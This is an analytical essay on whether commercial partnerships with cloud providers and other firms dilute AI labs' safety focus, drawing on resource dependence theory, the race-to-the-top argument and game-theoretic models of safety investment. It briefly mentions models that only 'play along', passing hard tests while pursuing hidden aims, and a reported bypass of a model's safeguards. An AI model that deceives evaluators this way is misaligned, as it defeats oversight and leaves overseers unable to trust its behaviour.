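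Another objection is that a lab has its own reputation to protect and will lose customers if its model causes harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces encourage care over small risks and accidents involving a company's own customers. They work less well for catastrophes that hit outsiders, and a company can't pay for damage beyond what it owns. Trout works for an AI insurance company and wants labs to insure against catastrophes, but the distinction holds with or without insurance. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risk than for product safety, where managers can count refunds, complaints and cancelled contracts.

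### Premise 4: money and influence

Scholars of organisations have long studied the idea that money brings influence. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed resource dependence theory, which explains what organisations do by the outside resources they depend on. Their case studies of Israeli managers and American defence contractors examined how governments exert this kind of control.

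Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008) explains that a resource is critical if an organisation could not keep functioning without it, even if it accounts for a small part of total costs. Dependence also grows when few suppliers control the resource and when they can decide freely who gets it, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The external control of organizations*. Computing power for a frontier lab fits all three conditions rather well.

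Pfeffer and Salancik built on an earlier account of power between two parties. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other provides, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. The power of B over A then equals the dependence of A on B:

*P*(B over A) = *D*(A on B)

A partner can hold this kind of power for years without making a demand, so a lack of demands from Microsoft would not prove that OpenAI was free to ignore its wishes. This also makes the premise hard to refute, so we should be cautious about accepting it.

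The theory also predicts changes inside the lab, because departments gain power when they can solve an organisation's most pressing problems. Nienhüser's example is a legal department that becomes important when the law changes. If a lab's most pressing problem is keeping a large partner happy, its product and infrastructure teams should gain more influence over how chips are allocated. The same logic can favour safety staff, who would become essential to the company after a serious incident or a government order to suspend a model.

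One objection to this argument is that partners need labs too. In *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, Corden (2026) bases the 70% estimate on Microsoft's filings. Microsoft would therefore hurt itself badly by cutting OpenAI off.

Emerson argued that equal dependence doesn't cancel power out, because each side can still exert a great deal of control over the other. He also suggested that the relationship itself might control both. That seems to describe two companies that both need the next model to sell. Safety tests can come under pressure even if neither company bullies the other. Mutual dependence protects better against something only one side wants, such as an unusual contract term, than against pressure that both sides share.

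#### What a second partner changes

A lab can reduce a partner's power by finding another partner. Suppose a lab sells $8 billion of access a year through one cloud provider, which threatens to stop selling the model unless the lab shortens a test. With no alternative, the lab could lose the whole $8 billion. If a second provider offers the same model and three quarters of the customers would switch to it, the possible loss falls to $2 billion, which makes the threat much weaker even though the first provider's sales haven't changed.

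Davis and Cobb's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009) describes finding and maintaining alternatives as standard practice in manufacturing. OpenAI did this in April 2026, when it gained the right to sell through Microsoft's competitors. But Microsoft kept its stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and a second reseller does not reduce a shareholder's influence.

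Each new partner brings another set of promises and another product to support, so adding partners may make a lab busier even as it makes the lab harder to pressure. A second partner makes it easier for the lab to refuse a request only if the two partners want different things. When Amazon, Google and Microsoft all want a new Claude model as soon as possible, Anthropic can't avoid the pressure by moving customers from one to another.

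Savings are another source of independence. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can afford to turn down a partner's offer. But Anthropic has also promised to spend several times its cash on hand on computing, which makes it less free to refuse.

Partnership can even help a lab stay independent. Hillman, Withers and Collins (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, reviewed five ways of reducing dependence: mergers, joint ventures and similar agreements, board seats, political action, and changes of executives. Davis and Cobb rank alliances as less constraining than mergers. A lab that needs a cloud company's computers might have to choose between signing a contract with that company and being bought by it, and the contract would probably leave the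 lab more say over safety.

#### How good is the theory?

Scholars disagree about how well supported resource dependence theory is. Nienhüser judged it empirically well confirmed. Casciaro and Piskorski, in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption* (2005), thought it was more an appealing metaphor than a basis for testable research. They blamed this partly on ambiguities in the original model and proposed a clearer version. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich's *More than a Metaphor* (2013) makes the same complaint.

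Davis and Cobb criticized the original studies of mergers and shared directors for comparing whole industries, since a pattern across industries need not hold for individual firms. For example, the 1978 book reported how often competitors shared board members, although US law had banned the practice since 1914. The data probably grouped companies that didn't really compete. One category included the drug maker Merck, the cosmetics firm Avon and a paint company. The theory gives good reasons to look for a partner's influence on a lab, but we can't use it to estimate how strong that influence is.

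### Premise 5: internal rules

Labs have rules that should help them resist commercial pressure. Anthropic, like OpenAI's business arm, is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less, which would suggest they think it has some effect. Google's optional shares in Anthropic carry no vote, so Google couldn't use them to vote down a safety decision.

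However, a duty to balance two interests leaves directors to decide how much each one counts. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting Anthropic's founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. These arrangements protect Anthropic fairly well from a partner that tries to take control, but less well if the founders decide that pleasing the partner is worth a shorter test. Critics also point to OpenAI, where the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned within days.

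Resource dependence theory gives reason to doubt that leaving the last word to safety-minded founders, as defenders may propose, would protect safety. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that individual leaders explain relatively little of what organisations do compared with the circumstances they work in. Emerson described a subtler problem, in which the weaker party in a relationship changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. People in a lab might reluctantly shorten one test and end up believing that the longer version was never necessary. A written rule would then help little, because the same people would interpret it.

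None of this shows that rules are useless, but premise 5 is true as long as they don't fully offset the pressure, which is easy to believe of almost any rule. A critic who defends only this weak claim can't conclude that the harm is large, because the premise would still be true if strong rules removed nine tenths of the effect.

### How much of this is about partnerships?

Many people who worry about commercial pressure on AI labs aren't talking about partnerships in particular. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team until he resigned in 2024, complained that the company put products ahead of safety. That complaint could apply as much to ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells directly, as to anything it supplies to Microsoft.

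Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an essay from the same year, attributes changes in labs' approach to safety to the cost of building new models. It argues that labs need something like $100 billion, and can get it only by looking normal to traditional investors or by belonging to a big technology company. Their approach to safety then becomes more like that of the big companies, "not because the culture has changed" but because they need the money. A lab would need that money even if it had no resellers. The essay expected Anthropic to face the same tension eventually.

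Among academic critics, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about AI's risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. His complaint is about what companies must tell the public when they sell shares. Trout gives two further reasons labs neglect safety: they race for market share, and each lab pays up front for safety research that also benefits its competitors. Both reasons would exist even if labs sold directly to customers, without partners.

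The broad claim that commercial activity corrupts a safety mission therefore has plenty of explicit support. The narrower claim that partnerships do so relies more on general theories of incentives and power, which were developed with other industries in mind.

| Premise | What a lab faces if it only sells directly | What a partner may add |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Customers expect a reliable service and better models | Contract terms and launch plans that suit one large company |
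| Shared resources | Its own users compete for chips and staff | Integration work and sudden demand from the partner's customers |
| Measurement | Sales are easier to count than harm avoided | Another group of managers who judge the lab by sales |
| Dependence | Investors and computing suppliers have influence | A distributor with influence, which may also be an investor and supplier |
| Internal rules | Leaders may bend rules to keep up with competitors | A reason to bend them for one company |

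A lab faces the pressures in the middle column even without a partner. If it ended its partnerships but still tried to raise the same money and release models at the same pace, it would keep most of these pressures. It would no longer face the launch plans or the single powerful distributor, and the narrower claim depends on how much those matter.

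## The argument that partnerships pay for safety and spread it

Defenders of partnerships expect a lab with more customers to do more for safety. Their case has five premises. Safety research needs the most capable models, and partners supply the revenue to build them. Business customers want models they can rely on, so they reward careful labs. A careful lab that succeeds pushes competitors and lawmakers towards higher standards. Wide use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. A deal that a careful lab declines will go to a less careful one.

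The claims about competitors, lawmakers and less careful suppliers concern the whole industry. If they are true, a partnership could make the world safer even while it diluted the lab's own safety focus. Only the claims about revenue, customers and learning from use are arguments that partnerships don't dilute that focus.

### Revenue for research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons to do safety research on the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, don't work on small models. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge them. Researchers also need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

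Those models cost far more than they did when Anthropic started. Its first funding round raised $124 million in May 2021, according to *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's strategy. Anthropic's spending commitments, mostly for computing, are now thousands of times that sum. Few donors could pay that much, but customers spent billions on Claude through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026.

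Much safety research doesn't need the largest models, though, and some of the best examples are Anthropic's own. Its researchers studied small language models and found a mechanism behind much of their ability to learn from examples in a request. To study deception, Anthropic planned to train dangerous tendencies into models too weak to do harm, and it ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm. The case for needing the largest models is strongest in the last stage of research, when someone has to check whether a method that worked on a small model still works on a large one.

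The money may not have to come from partners, either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026 and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is almost fourteen times its cloud marketplace sales for the first half of the year. Defenders can reply that investors paid so much because they expected sales to keep growing, and nearly half of those sales came through cloud providers. So partners probably helped raise the share price, but a lab that wanted fewer of them would have had other ways to pay for research.

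Revenue helps safety only if it funds safety work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announces a fund that will hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline, so commercial success could enlarge the fund. The fund's suggested uses, however, are large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI displaces. Anthropic says it keeps safety research inside the company because the research has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. This is more reassuring about research that improves the product than about research that might find a reason not to sell it at all.

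Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its need for large models "forces us to confront a difficult trade-off", because research meant to make AI safe could speed up the release of dangerous systems. The premise also has no natural stopping point, because each generation of models creates a need for new safety research, which justifies building the next generation and finding the revenue for it.

### Customers who want reliable models

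Anthropic's leaders say safety attracts customers. Dario Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to large firms, and that "businesses value trust and reliability." His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made a similar point in WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" On this view, a lab that publishes its models' limits and known ways around their safeguards is like a car maker that publishes crash-test results.

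Partners should strengthen this demand. A bank's compliance department can refuse to approve a model that leaks customer records, and it can test for leaks more thoroughly than an individual subscriber. A software company that sells the model under its own name will also hear customers' complaints about it.

Whether the demand extends to catastrophic risk depends on what customers can observe. Anthropic divides its safety research into training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and checking whether the training succeeded. Customers benefit directly from better training. The checking includes looking for models that are only "playing along", passing even very hard tests while pursuing aims of their own. Such a model would also do well in the bank's trial, so the bank couldn't tell it from a trustworthy model and would have little reason to pay more for the trustworthy one.

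In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic. Amodei answered with a list of things the company had done for safety that were "very costly to us commercially" (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). One item is the strict safeguards that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons. These safeguards wouldn't belong on the list if customers rewarded them enough to cover their cost. Their inclusion is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe, and also evidence that customers don't pay for all of that protection.

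Product work can still help reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, made AI systems more useful and therefore more valuable. Anthropic argues that it was also safety research, because later methods for controlling stronger models build on it. Similarly, a bank that pays for a model criminals can't trick may be funding defences that would also stop a terrorist. Customer demand therefore supports product safety quite well, but it helps reduce catastrophic risk only when the same work serves both purposes.

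### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument for commercial success concerns its effect on other companies, which he calls the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this should work. A careful lab publishes its safety techniques, which competitors can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors copy the practices to avoid losing staff. It also publishes detailed risk analyses, which help the public oversee the whole industry.

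Amodei's most concrete example is hiring. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. Partners therefore play a fairly small part in this account, mainly by making the lab rich and prominent enough that talented people want to join it.

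#### What did competitors copy?

The best-known example is the safety framework, a published policy saying which capabilities require which protections. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and other labs came later. Like Anthropic, OpenAI claims some credit for this spread. *How we think about safety and alignment* says OpenAI's framework helped inspire the commitments that 16 labs signed at a global summit. Governments hosted that summit, so the labs may have been responding to them as much as to each other.

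It is hard to credit market success for the spread of Anthropic's framework, because competitors began to copy it in 2023, before the company had much commercial influence and before its large partnerships could have made a difference. They may have copied it because Anthropic's staff were respected, because regulators were taking an interest, or because it was a good idea.

Copying has also been slow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, notes in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) that Meta published a framework 17 months after Anthropic. Adler agrees that competition can fix some faults, especially ones that annoy customers. When users complained about untrustworthy behaviour in OpenAI's models, its chief executive promised on a Sunday that some fixes would come that day. But pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. Adler calls this the "adoption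 problem", because every relevant developer has to adopt good enough practices and a race rewards only those who want to win it.

Labs can also copy each other when they retreat from safety commitments, as they may have done when four of them weakened or dropped their promises to pause. A company that believes other labs follow its good example should expect them to follow its bad example too.

A more recent case fits Amodei's account better. In autumn 2026, Anthropic volunteered to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then called for similar steps across the industry. By then Anthropic was one of the largest AI companies, and its size may well have helped. But the proposal spread through a government, and we can't tell from the timing whether officials would have listened to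 a smaller lab.

#### Lawmakers

Anthropic doesn't expect competition alone to be enough. One of the five goals in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law." Adler similarly concludes that a race to the top needs a legal floor, and credits Anthropic with never having claimed otherwise.

The race has a built-in weakness that a law would help with. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says Anthropic wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete." Yet on the web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei writes that building safe AI "isn't a niche concern or a competitive differentiator." Both statements can be true at different times. Once competitors have copied a safety practice, it no longer wins Anthropic customers or recruits, which weakens the commercial reason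 to keep it up.

Commercial success gives a lab money and standing that it can use in politics. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards, on condition that none of it goes towards electing candidates. A rich lab can also use its influence to get rules that suit it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

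A more recent complaint on Calvin's list concerns a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. Commercial success clearly makes lawmakers more likely to listen to a lab, but whether the public benefits depends on what the lab asks for, and the record on these bills is mixed.

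### Learning from use

OpenAI argues that releasing a model is a way to make AI safer. Under what it calls "iterative deployment", the company releases a series of gradually stronger systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. It once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects steady progress, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

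OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restates the case as it applies to models that work on their own for long periods: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in every million conversations, at random.

| Conversations | Chance of seeing the mistake at least once | Expected number of mistakes |
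|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (laboratory tests) | 10% | 0.1 |
| 3 million (limited release) | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion (wide release) | Almost 100% | 1,000 |

Laboratory tests would probably miss the problem, but a limited release would probably find it. A wide release would add little knowledge and about a thousand more mistakes. OpenAI's evidence from 2026 fits the case of the limited release. A small number of people inside the company used the new model under monitoring, and OpenAI paused access when problems appeared. That is a good argument for a trial period, but it doesn't show that finding a model's problems requires putting it into every office program.

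Partners such as hospitals, banks and software companies will use a model in ways that the lab's staff wouldn't think of, and some have experts looking for weaknesses. The technology analyst Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, notes that Amazon appears to have reported the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that preceded the US government's order to suspend the model. Amazon had both a reason to look for weaknesses and the ability to find them. Anthropic considered the finding minor because the demonstration it reviewed turned up only simple, known software flaws. The lab can use such failures to improve its next model only if it hears about them, and it may not if the partner runs the model and keeps the records.

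Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects to the company's account of this history. According to Fortune (2025), he worries that the account sets a burden of proof that favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A lab that expects to learn about dangers by releasing models will seldom have strong evidence of danger beforehand.

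Trial and error also works only when society can survive the errors. A lab can correct a model that gives bad office advice, but it can't undo an epidemic. OpenAI accepts part of this point, saying it may restrict a model to trusted users or controlled settings when the risks outweigh the benefits. So for catastrophic risk, even OpenAI's version of the premise supports careful, limited access more than mass distribution.

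### If the careful lab says no

The last premise is that if a lab refuses a deal, someone worse will take it. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, applies this reasoning to the whole company. In a passage Lansing quotes, it argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

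Microsoft's office software is a favourable example for this argument. It already ran OpenAI's models when Microsoft added Claude, so if Anthropic had refused, users would have been left with OpenAI's models. How much worse that would have been depends on the measure. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first in five of its six areas, but gave both companies the same grade for existential safety.

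Some simple algebra helps show when the argument works. Let *C* be the expected harm if the careful lab supplies the partner, and *R* the expected harm if a less careful rival does. Let *q* be the chance that a rival would take the deal, and *S* the harm that signing does elsewhere, for example by moving staff away from catastrophic-risk research. If no lab takes the deal, the harm is zero. Signing then reduces expected harm only if:

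*qR > C + S*

The table uses invented numbers, with *C* fixed at 2.

| Situation | *R* | *S* | Signing reduces harm if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less careful rival, no harm elsewhere | 5 | 0 | 40% |
| Much less careful rival, some harm elsewhere | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| Much less careful rival, serious harm elsewhere | 5 | 3 | No possible value |
| Rival almost as careful, no harm elsewhere | 2.2 | 0 | 91% |

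Some deals are unjustified even if a rival is certain to step in. The calculation leaves out the product's benefits, which might justify a deal on their own. It also treats *q* as known, although a lab that wants the money has a reason to overestimate it.

Anthropic's own conduct suggests it doesn't think the argument covers every case. It doesn't sell to companies based in China, and it refused the Pentagon's terms even though the military had other suppliers. *Anthropic Thinks Its Own Success Is Key to Making AI Safe* (2026), a page from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions Pentagon agreements with seven major technology companies to put AI into classified systems. If another lab was going to take the work anyway, the replaceability argument would have been a reason to sign and try to moderate the military's use from inside. By refusing, Anthropic kept its model out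 of uses it objected to and made the dispute public.

Several labs can also make this argument at once, each believing that it is the careful one. If they all act on it, they will accept every deal, including ones they would all prefer nobody to take.

### Thompson on sincere belief

The replaceability argument relies on a lab's judgement that it is more careful than its rivals. Thompson worries about what that judgement allows a company to do. He thinks Anthropic means its warnings about its own models, which many cynics dismiss as marketing, and that this sincerity makes it a more formidable competitor.

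Thompson argues that if AI models become interchangeable, the profits will go to whoever deals directly with the user. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to bring users to its own products, collect data on how they work and limit what others can do with its models. He observes that the company also has safety reasons for moves like these. With Fable 5, it began keeping all user data for 30 days, which it said was necessary to prevent people from getting around the safeguards. Thompson can imagine safety one day becoming a reason to train models on that data too. The retention policy puts Anthropic at odds with one of its largest partners, Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to keep what their own workflows teach an AI system.

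Anthropic also announced that Fable 5 would give weaker help to people building competing frontier models, without telling them. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but the restriction would also have held back its competitors. The company soon changed the policy, and it now sends such requests to an older model and tells the user.

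According to Thompson, Anthropic's staff believe that they alone take the dangers seriously enough, so they don't see these choices as a conflict between mission and profit. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that every such policy turns out to be good for business. He contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which he thinks lost its lead partly because of conflict between its researchers and its consumer business. He compares Anthropic most closely to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right.

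In Thompson's account, the worry is that a lab's belief in its own safety helps it gain power over its partners, rather than the usual fear that partners will pull the lab away from safety. The account also suggests that a profitable safety measure tells us little about a lab's motives, even if the measure is a good one. The Pentagon refusal and the biological safeguards cost Anthropic money, which is evidence that its safety policies aren't purely commercial, and Thompson doesn't claim they are.

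### The cost of being ahead

Some people in AI safety think Anthropic's success is the danger. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI on their own. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company in September over safety. Adler's remark is second-hand and gives no figures, but it shows that some of the people the race to the top should impress have turned against the company leading it.

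Critics worry about speed, because a stronger Claude gives competitors a reason to hurry and brings in revenue that pays for an even stronger model. Amodei concedes that although leading helps a company raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field."

Anthropic once acted on this concern, somewhat to its own disadvantage. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, because the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. By 2026 the company was less cautious about leading. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei takes the milder view that a company can still drive a race to the top without being in the lead, but with less force.

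The disagreement is about how much extra influence a lab gains by being first rather than a close second, and how much faster everyone moves as a result. Nobody has measured either. Safety frameworks began to spread when Anthropic was small, which suggests that a lab can have influence without a commercial lead.

Two of the arguments for partnership also conflict. The race-to-the-top argument is strongest for a lab that is ahead, while the replaceability argument is strongest for a lab whose model is no better than its rivals', because the partner can then get the same thing elsewhere. If Anthropic has the strongest model, a partner it turns down will have to settle for a weaker one, so refusing the deal keeps some capability off the market. A lab that is catching up can therefore say with some justification that its deals add little to the danger, but that argument becomes much weaker once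 the lab takes the lead.

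## Who gains from paying for safety when several companies share a model

Customers who want reliable models can fund safety work only if their money reaches the company that does it. When a lab makes a model safer, every firm that builds products on it spends less on accidents. The lab receives some of that saving through its fees, but seldom all of it, so it may skip safety work that would have been worth its cost for the companies as a group.

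In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses game theory to work out when this happens. Tsoy models one upstream provider, such as a lab, and several competing downstream firms. The example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

### The order of play

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
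2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers, each deciding how much to sell.

Each company tries to maximize its profit and anticipates how the others will respond. In the basic version, the firms using the model bear the whole cost of accidents, through fines or lost reputation. The provider bears none of it but can charge more for a safer model.

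The cost to a firm of each unit it sells is:

*c = a + b/n^β*

Here *n* is the number of safety training examples behind the product. *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, including accidents that no training can prevent. *b* is the extra cost of accidents with very little training, and *β* is how quickly training reduces that extra cost. If *a* is 2 cents, *b* is 10 cents and *β* is 0.5, a product with 100 examples behind it costs 3 cents a unit. With 400 examples it costs 2.5 cents, and with 1,600 it costs 2.25 cents, because each added example saves less than the one before.

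The provider's examples are less useful to a firm than the firm's own, because they don't come from its line of business. Tsoy therefore raises the number of provider examples to a power *ρ* between 0 and 1 before adding it to the number of the firm's examples. With *ρ* at 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as 100 of the firm's.

Each firm's target for total training doesn't depend on how much the provider has done. If the target is 400 and the provider's work is worth 100, the firm adds 300. If the provider's work is worth 250, the firm adds 150. The product becomes safer than the target requires only if the provider goes past 400 by itself, in which case the firm adds nothing. A lab could therefore reduce its safety focus without making its partners' products less safe, because the partners would pay for the difference.

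### Why the provider may do too little

Suppose a piece of safety work would cost the provider 10 and save each of three firms 5. The total saving is 15, so the four companies together would be 5 better off. But if the provider receives only half of those savings through its fees, it gets 7.5, which is less than the work costs, so it doesn't do the work.

| Firms using the model | Total saving | Provider receives | Worth doing for the group? | Does the provider do it? |
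|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | No | No |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | Breaks even | No |
| 3 | 15 | 7.5 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | Yes | Breaks even |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | Yes | Yes |

The three firms could solve this by promising the provider 3.5 each, which would leave the provider with a gain of 0.5 and each firm 1.5 better off. In Tsoy's game they make no such promise, because bargaining starts after the provider has spent its money and each firm bargains only for itself. A large partner that signs before training begins might do better. When Google supplies its own products, it would keep the whole 15, so it would do the safety work.

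The shortfall can be larger than the provider's share suggests. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with *ρ* at 0.5, a provider that captures half of the gain does only about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. This applies while the firms are still adding training of their own, so much of the loss is money wasted on several firms separately doing work that the provider could have done once. The products are less safe only if the provider's best effort would have taken the model past the firms' target.

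### Why the firms may do more than the industry wants

Competition has the opposite effect on the downstream firms. A travel agency with fewer chatbot accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. All the agencies have this incentive, so they all spend more on safety than they would if they agreed to maximise their joint profit.

The size of this effect depends on how similar the firms' products are, which Tsoy measures from 0 to 1. With three firms, a similarity of 0.5 and *β* at 0.5, the formulas imply that each firm aims for about 40% more safety training than would maximise industry profit. If customers' benefits count as well, the same firms do about 11% too little. With a similarity of 0.9, they do too much even when customers' benefits count, though this calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to people.

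The provider in Tsoy's model may underinvest, but not always. When it does all the training itself, fierce competition among its customers can lead it to invest more than would maximize the industry's profit.

### Partners, fees and rules

Safety work is more attractive to the provider when more firms share its model, because every firm benefits from the same training. With *ρ* at 0.5 and a flat fee, doubling the number of firms quadruples the provider's training, as long as the firms are still adding their own. But more competitors also means less profit for each firm, so each lowers its target. Total safety can therefore fall as the first few competitors arrive, then rise again once there are enough for the provider to do all the training. For everyday errors, this is a reason to expect a lab with many partners to do more safety work than a lab with few.

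The provider's share of the gain also depends on the type of fee. A fee for each token (the small pieces of text by which labs meter use) raises a firm's cost per sale and loses it business to competitors, so the firm will accept only a lower fee. If bargaining gives the provider half of the gain under a flat subscription, then with three firms it gets 45% under a token fee when similarity is 0.5, and 36% when similarity is 0.9. In Tsoy's model, labs' metered sales therefore reward safety work less than flat subscriptions would.

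Tsoy also considers competing providers. If firms can switch providers at some cost, competition lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment. If a firm uses an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), no provider does further safety work for it, and total safety is generally lower.

Making the provider liable for accidents has little effect if the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and everyone invests as before. New liability, by contrast, encourages investment by making accident prevention more valuable, but also discourages it by reducing the profits that make investment worthwhile. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the harm.

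Minimum safety standards never reduce total safety in this model, provided the companies stay in business. A standard for the firms' finished products has no effect if they would have met it anyway, and a higher one makes them train more without making the provider train less. A standard for the provider's model shifts work from the firms to the provider, which can do it once for everyone. Tsoy finds that a moderate standard for the provider's model raises the combined benefit to companies and customers whenever the firms were doing some training themselves. Very strict standards could make firms give up the model or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider avoids this risk but requires public money.

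### A model in which weak rules backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a less reassuring result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In the simplest version of their model, one provider and one firm first agree how to divide the revenue. The provider then develops the technology to some level of safety, and the firm makes it safer still. Safer products earn more, but doubling the size of a safety improvement quadruples its cost.

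The table uses the simplest numbers from Laufer and colleagues, with revenue equal to the final safety level and split equally. They work through the first and last columns themselves. The middle column applies their formulas with the equal split held fixed.

| | No rule | Firm must reach 0.49 | Provider must reach 0.5 and firm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Firm adds | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
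| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Provider's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Firm's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the provider knows that the firm will add 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the provider does. If the provider added nothing, the product would be half as safe and earn half as much. A rule requiring 0.49 removes this risk, because the firm must reach that level or leave the market. By adding nothing, the provider then loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. In the worked example by Laufer and colleagues, the companies also renegotiate the split, which gives the provider about 88% of the revenue, and final safety is again 0.49.

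They prove that, unless one company takes all the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires however the two companies divide it. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares such a rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect all their ingredients but places no requirements on large suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. Rules for both companies work better because each can count on the other to do its part. In the last column, both earn more than they would without a rule.

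Tsoy doesn't find this backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost formula and its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. Two differences seem to matter most. The first is that Tsoy's firms have a target for total safety, so they make up for a careless provider even without a rule, and a weak rule gives the provider nothing new to exploit. In the earlier model, the firm adds a fixed amount and lets the total fall. The second is the timing of payment. Tsoy's provider bargains after doing its safety work, so a careless one gets a lower fee, whereas the companies in the earlier model settle the split before either invests.

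Real partnerships include both arrangements. OpenAI pays Microsoft at a rate the companies set years ahead, before OpenAI had built the models that will earn the money. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contracts, so they can spend less if a new model disappoints them. The second arrangement gives a lab more reason to keep up its safety work, at least on faults that customers notice. Neither theoretical model measures how strong these effects are. The journal version of *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* describes its numbers as illustrations, "not calibrated measurements of contemporary regulation."

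### When the harm falls on outsiders

Tsoy's model covers frequent, low-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Its formula assumes that accidents become steadily rarer with more training and cost a predictable amount per sale. An epidemic started with an AI model's help would fit neither assumption. Tsoy's model also assumes that the firms are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business.

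Catastrophes also differ from chatbot errors in that most of the victims would never have bought the product or signed a contract with anyone who sold it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Suppose the safety work in the earlier illustration still costs 10, but now saves each of the three firms only 1 and spares outsiders 30. The work is worth 33 to society but only 3 to the firms, so it wouldn't get done even if the provider and the firms cooperated perfectly.

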